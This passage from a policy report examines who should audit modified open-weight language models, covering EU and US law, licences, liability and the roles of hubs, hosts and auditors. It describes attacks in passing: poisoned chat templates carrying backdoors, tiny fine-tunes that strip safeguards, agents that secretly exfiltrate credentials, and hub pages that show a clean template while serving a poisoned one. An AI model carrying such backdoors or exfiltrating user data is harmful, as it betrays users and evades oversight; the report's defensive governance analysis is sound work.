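The fixed figure can be much stricter than the ordinary threshold. In the 7-billion-parameter example, it is less than a seventh of the ordinary threshold, though still about 13,000 times the compute the fine-tuner used. One pass through the Hermes 4 data on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2.5 × 10²² operations, or three-quarters of the fixed figure. But the ordinary threshold applies to Hermes 4 70B, because Meta has published roughly how much text it used to train Llama 3.1, and the same pass is only about 1% of that threshold.

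A fine-tuner who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the added data. The fine-tuner has to test the model's safety only if the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the fine-tuner has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, test it adversarially, and report serious incidents.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. They must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission won't treat a licence as open-source if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires this above 700 million monthly users, so it doesn't appear to qualify. The Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen 3 has no such limit.

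Responsibility for a modification below the threshold is less clear. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible, even though it didn't make the change. Orrick sees an exception when the fine-tuner releases the model under its own name, as Nous Research does. If Orrick is right, the name on a model could affect who is responsible more than the compute used to modify it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

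### Whether compute is the right test

The Commission defends the threshold mainly as a way to keep duties proportionate, since most fine-tuners change a small part of what a model does and shouldn't all have to do a model provider's paperwork. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because the same dataset takes more compute to train on a larger model. And a modification big enough to cross the threshold has probably used a lot of new data, which the copyright and training-data duties cover. The Commission expects few fine-tuners to cross the threshold now, but expects more to do so as they use more compute.

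The main objection is that a harmful change can take almost no compute, as with the ten-example fine-tune of GPT-3.5 Turbo, or none at all, as with a poisoned chat template. Endal, Vcric and colleagues, who are compliance professionals, raise this objection in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025) and add that fine-tuners may struggle to estimate the original compute without information from the base model's developer.

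*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several other tests, which also have weaknesses. A test based on company size is easy to apply but measures risk poorly. One based on the amount of fine-tuning data would miss small jobs that remove safeguards, and a fine-tuner could avoid it by stopping just below the limit.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort changes by type. The proposal would count minor fine-tuning and system prompts as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking as substantial. This is closer to what an auditor cares about, but somebody still has to decide which fine-tuning is minor. In the Grok case, a change to the system prompt was enough to do the damage, even though the proposal would count it as insubstantial.

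Compute is only an indicator, so the Commission could still treat a modification that used little compute as significant. Removing the safeguards from one of the most capable open-weight models might qualify, because it could change the systemic risk. A backdoor that makes a small model favour one supplier probably wouldn't qualify.

A lower threshold wouldn't lead to many safety audits either, because most of the additional fine-tuners it covered would have to document their training, not test their models. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must provide that documentation, but a poor way to decide which models need testing.

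### Rules for hubs, hosts and apps

When somebody uploads a model to a hub, the Commission treats the uploader, not the hub, as the provider. The hub's main EU duties come from the Digital Services Act, which requires it to let people report illegal content, deal with the reports, and give uploaders reasons when it removes something. The Act doesn't impose a general duty to monitor uploads, and a hub normally isn't liable for an illegal file it doesn't know about. Hugging Face therefore doesn't break this law by failing to scan chat templates, but it could be liable if it ignored a credible report of a poisoned one.

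A host that runs someone else's model usually has no duties under the AI Act's model rules, because those rules bind only providers. It doesn't have to prove which version it is running. But if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway becomes the model's provider.

The operator of an app is usually the provider of an AI system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that builds a model into a customer chatbot under its own brand. Since 2 August 2026, such a company has had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't have to tell them which model it uses or who fine-tuned and compressed it.

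Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers all these parties, however small the modification, even if the system is open source. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A model with a hidden bias that steered patients away from cancer treatment could break the ban, but one that steered them between two equally good painkillers probably wouldn't, because the harm is too small.

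Enforcement of the model rules has just begun. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set concerned safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission can also investigate a model by testing it or appointing experts to do so, but these tests aren't a condition of release.

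### High-risk uses

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it serves a listed sensitive purpose or forms part of certain regulated products. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though special rules apply to public authorities.

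A hospital's letter-drafting model might not be high-risk if it only rewrites what doctors have recorded. If it also recommends treatment, it could count as a medical device, and medical-device law already requires an outside body to assess many of those.

Compute plays no part in deciding who is responsible for a high-risk system. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a fine-tuner, host or app operator can become the provider:

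- putting its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifying a high-risk system
- changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

Someone who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties, however little fine-tuning this takes. Before release, they would have to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the listed purposes they can do this assessment themselves, though some biometric systems need an outside body to do it. A substantial change later may require a new assessment.

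Amendments that took effect in July 2026 should help the new provider get the evidence it needs. The original supplier will have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system will also have to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. An exemption for free open-source tools and components could cover a volunteer who publishes a chat template, but it excludes general-purpose models, so the base model's developer couldn't use it.

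Each party's duties depend largely on what counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office was still working on guidelines on that question and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

### Security rules for software

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to assess security risks, check and list the components they use, and fix flaws throughout a support period. Most manufacturers will be able to assess their own products.

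A desktop app that runs models is clearly software. A file of weights is less clearly software, because the Act defines software as computer code. The case is stronger for a GGUF file, since its chat template is a program. A company that sells an app with a model inside will have to check its third-party components, including the model, whether or not the model file counts as software.

The Act doesn't cover people who publish free software with no commercial purpose. Lighter rules apply to foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects, and a hub doesn't become a distributor just by storing files. A hobbyist who compresses a model therefore has no obligations, but a company that builds the compressed file into its product must check it.

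### American laws on advanced AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fine-tuning counts towards the compute total, but only the compute that the developer itself used is included. The fine-tuner in the earlier example would need about 40 million times more compute to reach the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also aimed at large developers of frontier models, so it doesn't cover an ordinary fine-tuner either. Neither law exempts a large developer that fine-tunes its own frontier model and calls the result a new version.

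Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditing more directly. The original text of SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify AI models under state supervision. Developers who chose certification would gain some protection against injury lawsuits. The original text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. Neither text would require a fine-tuner to commission an audit.

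A fine-tuner assessing Illinois's SB 315, or any similar bill, should first check how it defines a developer and whether it sets a compute or revenue threshold. In the California and New York laws, these terms exclude most fine-tuners.

### Hidden changes as deception or computer crime

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A host that advertises Hermes 4 70B and serves a smaller model could therefore break the law even if a mistake in a settings file caused the switch.

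The case would be stronger against an app that takes money to favour a brand but presents its advice as neutral, because customers would want to know about the payment. Users can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, but most states have similar laws that let them. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims and omissions by businesses dealing with consumers.

Computer-crime law fits best when a model takes action. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to take information from a computer without authorization, or to intentionally damage a computer by sending it code or commands. If somebody published an agent that, like the SilentCall agents, secretly uploaded its users' credentials, prosecutors could argue that the users had agreed to run a coding assistant but not to give away their passwords. Victims can also sue, although they usually need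 at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Prosecutors would have to prove intent, so a fine-tuner who accidentally weakens a model's refusals doesn't commit this crime, and neither does a repackager who unknowingly passes on a backdoor. The Act is also unlikely to cover slanted advice, because the advice doesn't damage the user's computer or take anything from it.

### What the contracts add

Developers of base models have some control over fine-tuners through their licences. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence includes an acceptable use policy that forbids creating malicious code and intentionally deceiving people, and requires those who build on the model to tell users about known dangers. Someone who hid a backdoor in a Llama model would break these terms, and Meta could end their right to use it. The Apache licence on Qwen 3 has no such policy, but it requires anyone who passes on modified files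 to mark them as changed. An undeclared change to the weights or template would breach that condition.

These terms give the model's users little protection. Each licence is an agreement between the developer and the fine-tuner, so a user generally can't enforce it, and both licences disclaim any warranty.

Model hubs usually make uploaders responsible for what they publish and offer the service without guarantees. Hugging Face can remove malicious uploads under its own rules without a court order, which helps stop an attack but doesn't compensate anyone. A host's standard terms often limit what a customer can recover, sometimes to the fees paid over the past few months.

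A company with enough bargaining power can ask a host for better terms. A hospital, for example, could require the host to:

- serve only the files with the fingerprints in the audit report
- give notice before changing the model, its precision, template or system prompt
- record which version produced each answer
- allow the hospital's auditor to test the service
- report any security incident that affects the model

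If the host then served another version, the hospital would have to show only that the host broke the agreement, not that the other version was dangerous. A small app developer who accepts standard terms online rarely gets any of these protections.

### What a harmed user would have to prove

The best claim depends on the harm and on where the user lives.

| What happened | Most promising claim | Against whom | What the user has to show |
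|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice injured the user | Product liability | The company behind the app, and sometimes the fine-tuner | A defect, an injury, and a link between them |
| An agent leaked personal data | Data-protection law in the EU; negligence or computer-crime law in the US | The company responsible for the data, or whoever planted the backdoor | A breach of the relevant law and the harm it caused |
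| The user paid for one model and got another | Contract or consumer law | The company that took the payment | What the company promised and what it supplied |
| Slanted advice cost the user money | Deceptive-practice law | The business that made or profited from the misleading claim | The misleading claim or omission, and the loss it caused |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies through national laws to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless. The company can be liable for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and some damage to property. Destroyed or corrupted personal data also counts, but leaked data and purely financial losses don't. A company can't remove this liability in its terms of service.

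Suppose a health app tells a user to take a dangerous dose because someone added a backdoor to the app's model. The user can claim against the company that sells the app under its own name. They may also be able to claim against the fine-tuner, if it supplied the model commercially. Anyone who publishes free open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt, which would protect most hobbyist repackagers. The app company is still liable for the defect if it got the model from an exempt repackager.

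A fine-tuner who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others can count as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules don't set their own test, a modification is substantial under the directive if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen and adds to the danger. A small amount of training could be enough. But the fine-tuner has a defence if the fault lay in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect, as with a backdoor already in the base model.

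The defect is the hardest part to prove because even an expert may not find the trigger. Under the directive, a user with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the link to the injury, or both, provided the user shows they are likely.

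Even then, in most member states, the company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Because current tests are so limited, the company might argue that this exception covers a well-hidden backdoor. The argument would be much weaker for a poisoned chat template, which anyone can read. An audit report could help either side by showing which checks the company made or which obvious ones it skipped.

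A consumer who was misled but not injured can instead bring a claim under the EU's Digital Content Directive, which requires a digital service to match its description. For a continuing service, the trader has to prove that the service matched its description during the period in question. A subscriber who shows that answers changed for the worse can demand a repair or a price reduction, and in serious cases can cancel. The claim is against the business that sold the subscription, regardless of who altered the model.

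In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI harm caused by someone's fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability case against Character.AI, a chatbot company, go ahead over a teenager's suicide. She allowed claims about defects in the app's design but distinguished them from claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Under that distinction, an agent that runs a hidden command looks like a defective product, but one that gives slanted advice might not. Many states also bar product-liability claims for purely financial losses.

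A user harmed by a backdoored model may never find the person who planted the backdoor, who could have used an anonymous account on a model hub. US law broadly protects websites from claims over what other people post, though it is unsettled how far that protection covers model files. The user will usually have to sue the app's operator, and will need a dated record of the conversation and operator logs that show which version of the model was answering. If the operator didn't keep those logs, even an expert with a copy of the tampered file may be unable to prove that it produced the harmful answer.

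## Who should carry out the audit

In June 2025, before publishing their work on poisoned chat templates, Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio. Hugging Face asked for more detail, and the researchers explained how the hub's own pages help such an attack spread. A week after the first report, Hugging Face decided the problem wasn't a vulnerability in its system. It attributed the behaviour to how chat templates are displayed, planned no immediate changes, and said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio replied within a day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

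Both answers have some merit. The format allows everything a poisoned template does, and LM Studio can't vet every file on a site it doesn't run. But together, the two answers left the check to the people least likely to do it. Seventeen months later, Düzgün found five malicious models with poisoned templates on the hub.

### Four tests for assigning a check

An audit consists of many checks, and nobody is well placed to do all of them. Four tests help to assign each one:

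- **Access:** who has the files, data or records that the check needs?
- **Control:** who can stop the release if the model fails?
- **Cost:** who can afford the check?
- **Interest:** who gains if a bad model passes?

Performing an audit, paying for it and answering for its failure are separate jobs that often belong to different parties. The auditor needs access to the model and should gain nothing from passing a model that should fail. Whoever earns money from the model should pay for the audit. Whoever could have stopped the release should answer for a failure by explaining it, fixing it and compensating people where the law requires.

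| Party | Access | Control | Cost | Interest in a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Base weights and data; everything, if it also runs the fine-tuning | Closed models only | Usually can pay | Some, if it sells fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuner | Nearly everything | Full, until release | Often can't pay | Strong, especially if dishonest |
| Hub | Every public file, rarely the training data | Its own site | Can pay for automatic checks | Some, since more models attract more visitors |
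| Host | The files it runs | Its own service | Usually can pay | Strong, since it charges for answers |
| Interface operator | Its prompt, tools and answers; the files if it runs the model | Its own app | Can pay if the app earns money | Strong, since it wants to launch |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the others provide | None, unless a buyer or the law requires its approval | Needs someone to pay it | Depends on who pays |
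| User | Downloaded files, or only the answers | Their own use | Rarely can pay | None |

### Leaving it to the user

PyTorch Hub takes the same position as LM Studio. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares several hubs and finds that PyTorch Hub has no protections of its own. It runs whatever Python code a repository contains and leaves the responsibility entirely to the user.

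The best argument for leaving the audit to users is that only they know what they will do with a model. Someone who uses it to write limericks on an offline laptop has little to fear from a backdoor that steals passwords, and nobody else has a good reason to inspect that laptop. People also share unfinished models for free, and many would stop if they had to guarantee them.

But most users lack the access or skill to audit a model. People who use one through an app never see the model file. Those who download a model may be falsely reassured by its page. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* reports that an attacker can make the page display a clean template while the download contains a poisoned one.

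Leaving the check to users is also wasteful. If 10,000 people each spent ten minutes comparing the same template with the original, they would use about 1,700 hours on a job that the hub could do once. Users should still decide what to connect a model to, and report answers that look wrong.

### What developers and fine-tuners can do

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that rules on base developers will be necessary. These developers generally have the money and expertise to work out which modifications would make their models dangerous. They could then set safe limits, recommend tests for modified versions and label their own versions clearly.

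The three researchers also acknowledge that many possible duties are impractical for open models. A developer can withdraw a customer's access to a closed model, but it can't recall weights that anyone can copy. A developer held responsible for every modification might forbid them all, which would protect its market position and prevent a lot of useful work. A base developer should therefore be responsible for its original release and supply what others need to check later versions, including fingerprints and an official template.

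A platform can do more if it also runs the fine-tuning, because it can audit the job and refuse to release the model. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, recommends that cloud training platforms vet the data and the finished model before public release. This would also suit language models, though an outside auditor should recheck a sample of the results, since the platform earns money from the jobs it approves.

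A fine-tuner who trains on their own machines is often the only person who has the training data. Williams and colleagues suggest that a few fine-tuners may eventually need legal duties. These duties would apply only if the base model was already regulated and the fine-tuner either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable, such as a warning from the base developer. The fine-tuner would then have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

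This is a sensible way to limit the burden, but it targets severe risks from powerful models. It would miss a volunteer who unknowingly weakened a small model's refusals, and an attacker wouldn't register. Williams and colleagues themselves recommend monitoring actual harms before imposing such duties.

Volunteers who can't pay for audits wouldn't need to if they only had to provide an honest description and the records of what they did. Keeping the dataset, settings and checkpoints takes some storage and perhaps an hour's work. Some automated checks are also cheap, such as the audits run by Egler and colleagues' AI agent. A company that wants to make money from the model can pay for the rest of the audit. If nobody does, the model can remain available, labeled as unaudited.

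Most publishers don't disclose their training data, so even good records would be a big change. *When Models Meet Users* cites an analysis in which only 18% of models came with any information about bias. A fine-tuner's own test results should not count as an audit, because a dishonest fine-tuner gains more than anyone from a false pass.

### What a hub can check

A hub already has the files, so one check there can protect everyone who downloads them later. Fogel and colleagues want hubs to scan templates for the structure of a backdoor. They also argue that distributors and platform operators share responsibility with model developers.

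Hugging Face already accepts a similar role for program code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found it to be the only hub in the comparison with active, documented security measures. Its 2025 answer is harder to defend because it scans for malicious pickle files, which also use their format as designed. According to the same study, the hub labels models that pass its scans "Safe". People will reasonably rely on that label, so the hub should either check templates or say that the label doesn't cover them.

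Hubs can fairly object that they can't examine millions of models. Siddiq and colleagues counted about 2.1 million on Hugging Face in January 2026, with thousands more added every day, and consider manual review impractical and automated scanning insufficient. The objection is clearly right for tests of behaviour. At $1,000 per model, testing them all would cost about $2.1 billion, though testing the 1,000 most popular would cost $1 million.

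The objection is much weaker for file checks, because outsiders with far fewer resources, such as Hodgkinson and Düzgün, have already scanned templates in bulk. *Canary*, a project that scans templates without running the models, claims to have covered 185,000 models and found 24 malicious ones with no false positives. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this, and the count is hard to reconcile with Düzgün's larger scan, which found five. The projects may define "malicious" differently or have scanned at different times. A hub employee could read the 24 templates in an afternoon and check whether they are malicious.

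Code review is also a smaller job than the total number of models suggests. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five platforms, equivalent to about 2% of the models on Hugging Face alone. But the hub can't safely skip well-known publishers, because an attacker who hijacks a trusted account also gets its verified badge.

Hugging Face can probably afford to scan templates, since NVIDIA has announced that it will acquire the company (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). But the purchase strengthens the objection that gatekeeping may favour large firms, because NVIDIA publishes its own models and would own the site that decides whether competitors' models pass. Published rules and a right of appeal would help, as would labelling a model as unchecked and removing it only if there is evidence of harm.

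A hub's power to stop a release also does little good if it acts slowly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how people re-uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 models that broke its rules on sexual content. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. These were image and video models. Hugging Face has reacted much faster to malware, but how quickly it responds shouldn't depend on the type of complaint. It could commit to a deadline for acting on credible reports. *Monet* adds that hubs should share the fingerprints of models they remove, so that people can't upload the same files to another site.

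### Hosts and the companies behind apps

In the Stanford policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), Henderson, Qi and colleagues argue that policymakers should focus more on how people use modified models than on whether the base model is open or closed. They imagine someone who customises a model for a school app without realising that the fine-tuning has also removed its safeguards. The models they tested are now obsolete, but their argument doesn't depend on those models.

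The company behind the school app knows that children will use it, while the hub and base developer usually don't. The company also chooses the model, decides when to launch and collects any income, so it should answer to users for the whole product, including the parts others made. Henderson and colleagues recommend warning such companies that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and encouraging developers to share the tools needed to restore them.

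An operator that rents a model has limited access for an audit. It sees only the model's answers, and even documentation can be hard to get. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that built chatbots on GPT-4 and had trouble ensuring that OpenAI would provide the documentation it needed. A small operator can't force a large supplier to cooperate, but it can choose another supplier, and for a sensitive use it should treat missing evidence as a reason to do so.

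Each company may also have a reasonable legal argument that the duty belongs to someone else. Endal and colleagues' other example is Unique AI, a Swiss company that runs AI software for financial firms. After taking legal advice, it concluded that it was a distributor in most of its arrangements and that its suppliers kept the duties for the model. That may well be correct, but a bank's customers still need somebody to test the product, so the contracts should specify who will do it.

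A host is well placed to check the files it loads and record which version produced each answer. *Monet* suggests that hubs and API providers could also enforce protections, so that safety doesn't depend on whatever safeguards a model's developer has kept. For a language model, this might mean filtering dangerous answers, but a filter wouldn't detect a slanted recommendation, and some customers deliberately choose an uncensored model. Because the host earns money from every answer, someone else should verify its claims about what it serves.

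### Independent auditors and who pays them

Semgrep argues that AI needs the kind of outside scrutiny that software already gets from independent researchers, code auditors and people who test systems by trying to break in. It wants developers to let outsiders examine their data, filtering and training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, in which independent experts would verify developers' safety claims using non-public information and state how much assurance each audit gives.

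Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The top two aren't yet feasible. They wrote the proposal for the companies that build the most advanced models, so it needs some adjustment for a volunteer's fine-tune. Semgrep and several of the organisations behind the proposal test software or AI systems, so they could gain work from it.

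An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits pays it and can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new role. The researchers also want an accreditation programme, and a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation, similar to the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

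Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. For fine-tuned models, a fairly simple option is to have the buyer pay, because a false pass harms the hospital that buys a bad model, while the seller profits. Several hospitals could share the cost of one audit and publish the result. Brundage and colleagues would also write audit requirements into public purchasing and make them particularly strong for health and defence. This would give suppliers a reason to cooperate.

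A supervising body could check auditors without repeating every audit. If it repeated one audit in ten at random, an auditor who had approved 20 bad models would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one rechecked. Rechecking works best for checks with a clear answer, such as whether a file contains extra data. It works less well for hidden behaviour, because current tests can miss a backdoor even when the auditor does everything properly. Auditors should therefore be responsible for working competently and reporting honestly, but not for every backdoor found later.

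Requiring an audit for every release would favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more customers. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation often burdens small companies most and can increase market concentration. They also expect a shortage of qualified people if too many developers have to produce detailed safety evidence. Accreditation could worsen the shortage if only a few big auditors could afford it. Brundage and colleagues' idea of certificates for particular specialties would help, because a small team could qualify to check files without also qualifying in medicine.

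Unpaid outsiders should also keep a role. Independent developers and security researchers found much of the malware and many of the poisoned templates described earlier. Brundage et al. and the Stanford brief both call for legal protection for people who do such research in good faith.

### Matching the audit to the risk

Other industries already vary their checks with the size of a change. Aviation regulators treat a change as minor if it barely affects an aircraft's weight, strength or handling, but require certification of larger changes. In Europe, a medicine's manufacturer can make some small changes by notifying the regulator, but needs approval before making a change that could affect safety. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for modified models. A model's number of users, access to tools and field of use are probably better guides to the risk for the people using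 it than the amount of training.

The number of users matters mainly because it spreads the cost. If a thorough audit cost $20,000, it would come to 2 cents per user for a million users and $100 per user for 200. A hub could run its automatic checks on every model and test a model's behaviour once it passed, say, 10,000 downloads. Fake downloads would only make the tests happen sooner. An attacker could stay below the limit by uploading copies from many accounts, so the hub should combine the download counts of identical and closely related files.

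A model with access to tools can justify a full set of tests even if it has only a few dozen users. A model that only writes text can do damage only if a person acts on its bad advice, while an agent with access to email and payments can do the damage itself. Anyone who connects a model to tools that send data, spend money or change files should first have it tested with dummy versions of those tools.

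In health, hiring, credit or education, a small error can do lasting harm, and the people affected may have had no say in choosing the model. These uses should require an independent audit that includes the training data, even when there are few users. The strictest of the three measures should determine which audit is required, because averaging them would let a dangerous agent avoid an independent audit if few people used it.

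A model can also become riskier after release. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An audit report on a chat model should therefore expire when someone connects the model to a company's email.

### A health app built on a volunteer's model

Suppose a company wants to offer patients an app that answers questions about their medicines. It plans to rent a volunteer's fine-tune of an open model from a host. The app's field of use is enough to put it in the strictest group.

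| Check | Who performs it | Who pays | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, code, template and other files | Independent auditor, after the hub's automatic scan | Health company | Health company; the hub for what its scan claims to cover |
| Training data and log | Independent auditor, using the fine-tuner's records | Health company | Health company; the fine-tuner for the honesty of the records |
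| Medical answers, with the app's own prompt and tools | Independent auditor, with doctors and pharmacists | Health company | Health company; the auditor for the quality of its work |
| Which version the host serves | Independent auditor, using the host's logs or attestation | Health company | The host to the health company, and the health company to patients |
| Updates and complaints | Health company, which calls the auditor back when the model changes | Health company | Health company |

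The company pays for nearly everything because it chose to turn a free model into a medical product. It should offer to pay the volunteer for the time spent finding records and answering questions. The volunteer has to be honest about how they made the model, but they didn't promise it was fit for patients.

If the volunteer has lost the training data or refuses to share it, the company still shouldn't let the auditor skip the check. It could choose another model, or pay someone to redo the fine-tuning with documented data. The fine-tuning may be cheap, but assembling good medical data would cost much more.

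The company will want to launch on time, so it shouldn't be able to hide a bad result. Its contract with the auditor should allow publication of a summary and require the company to disclose a failed audit to any later auditor. One named person, such as the head of clinical safety, should be able to block the launch. Patients need an easy way to report a strange answer, but they shouldn't have to judge whether the model is safe.

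### An anonymous file that becomes popular

Suppose an anonymous account uploads a GGUF file, describes it as a faster version of a well-known model, and gets 50,000 downloads in three days. No company is behind the account, and the publisher may never answer a message. The hub is the only party that can act for everyone who might download the file.

| Check | Who performs it | Who pays | Who answers for a failure |
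|---|---|---|---|
| Name, code, template and extra data | Hub, at upload and after every change | Hub | Hub |
| Whether the file matches the original weights | Independent auditor chosen by the hub | A fund supported by hubs, hosts and makers of desktop apps | Auditor for the comparison; hub for acting on it |
| Hidden behaviour | Independent auditor chosen by the hub | The same fund | Auditor for its work; hub for describing the result accurately |
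| Whether to feature the file in a desktop app | The app's maker | The app's maker | The app's maker |
| Whether to sell access to the model | Any host that wants to offer it | That host | That host |
| What to connect it to on a private computer | User | User | User, if the app gave a clear warning |

The fund doesn't exist yet, so for now the hub would have to pay for these tests or leave the file labelled as untested. Once the file passes the download limit, the hub should stop promoting it in search results and trending lists until the file checks are complete. It should also ask the publisher for the source weights and compression settings. If the publisher supplies them, the auditor can try to rebuild the file.

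If the publisher doesn't reply within a few days, the hub can leave the file available through a direct link and label its origin as unconfirmed. Many honest people publish anonymously, so silence isn't enough reason to delete a file. But if the file contains a poisoned template or hidden program, the hub should disable it and send its fingerprint to other hubs, hosts and app makers.

The uploader is most to blame for deliberate tampering but may never be found, so the companies that helped spread the file have to answer for their own decisions. LM Studio doesn't have to test every file on Hugging Face, but if it features this one in its own catalogue, it has recommended the file to its users and should have checked it first.
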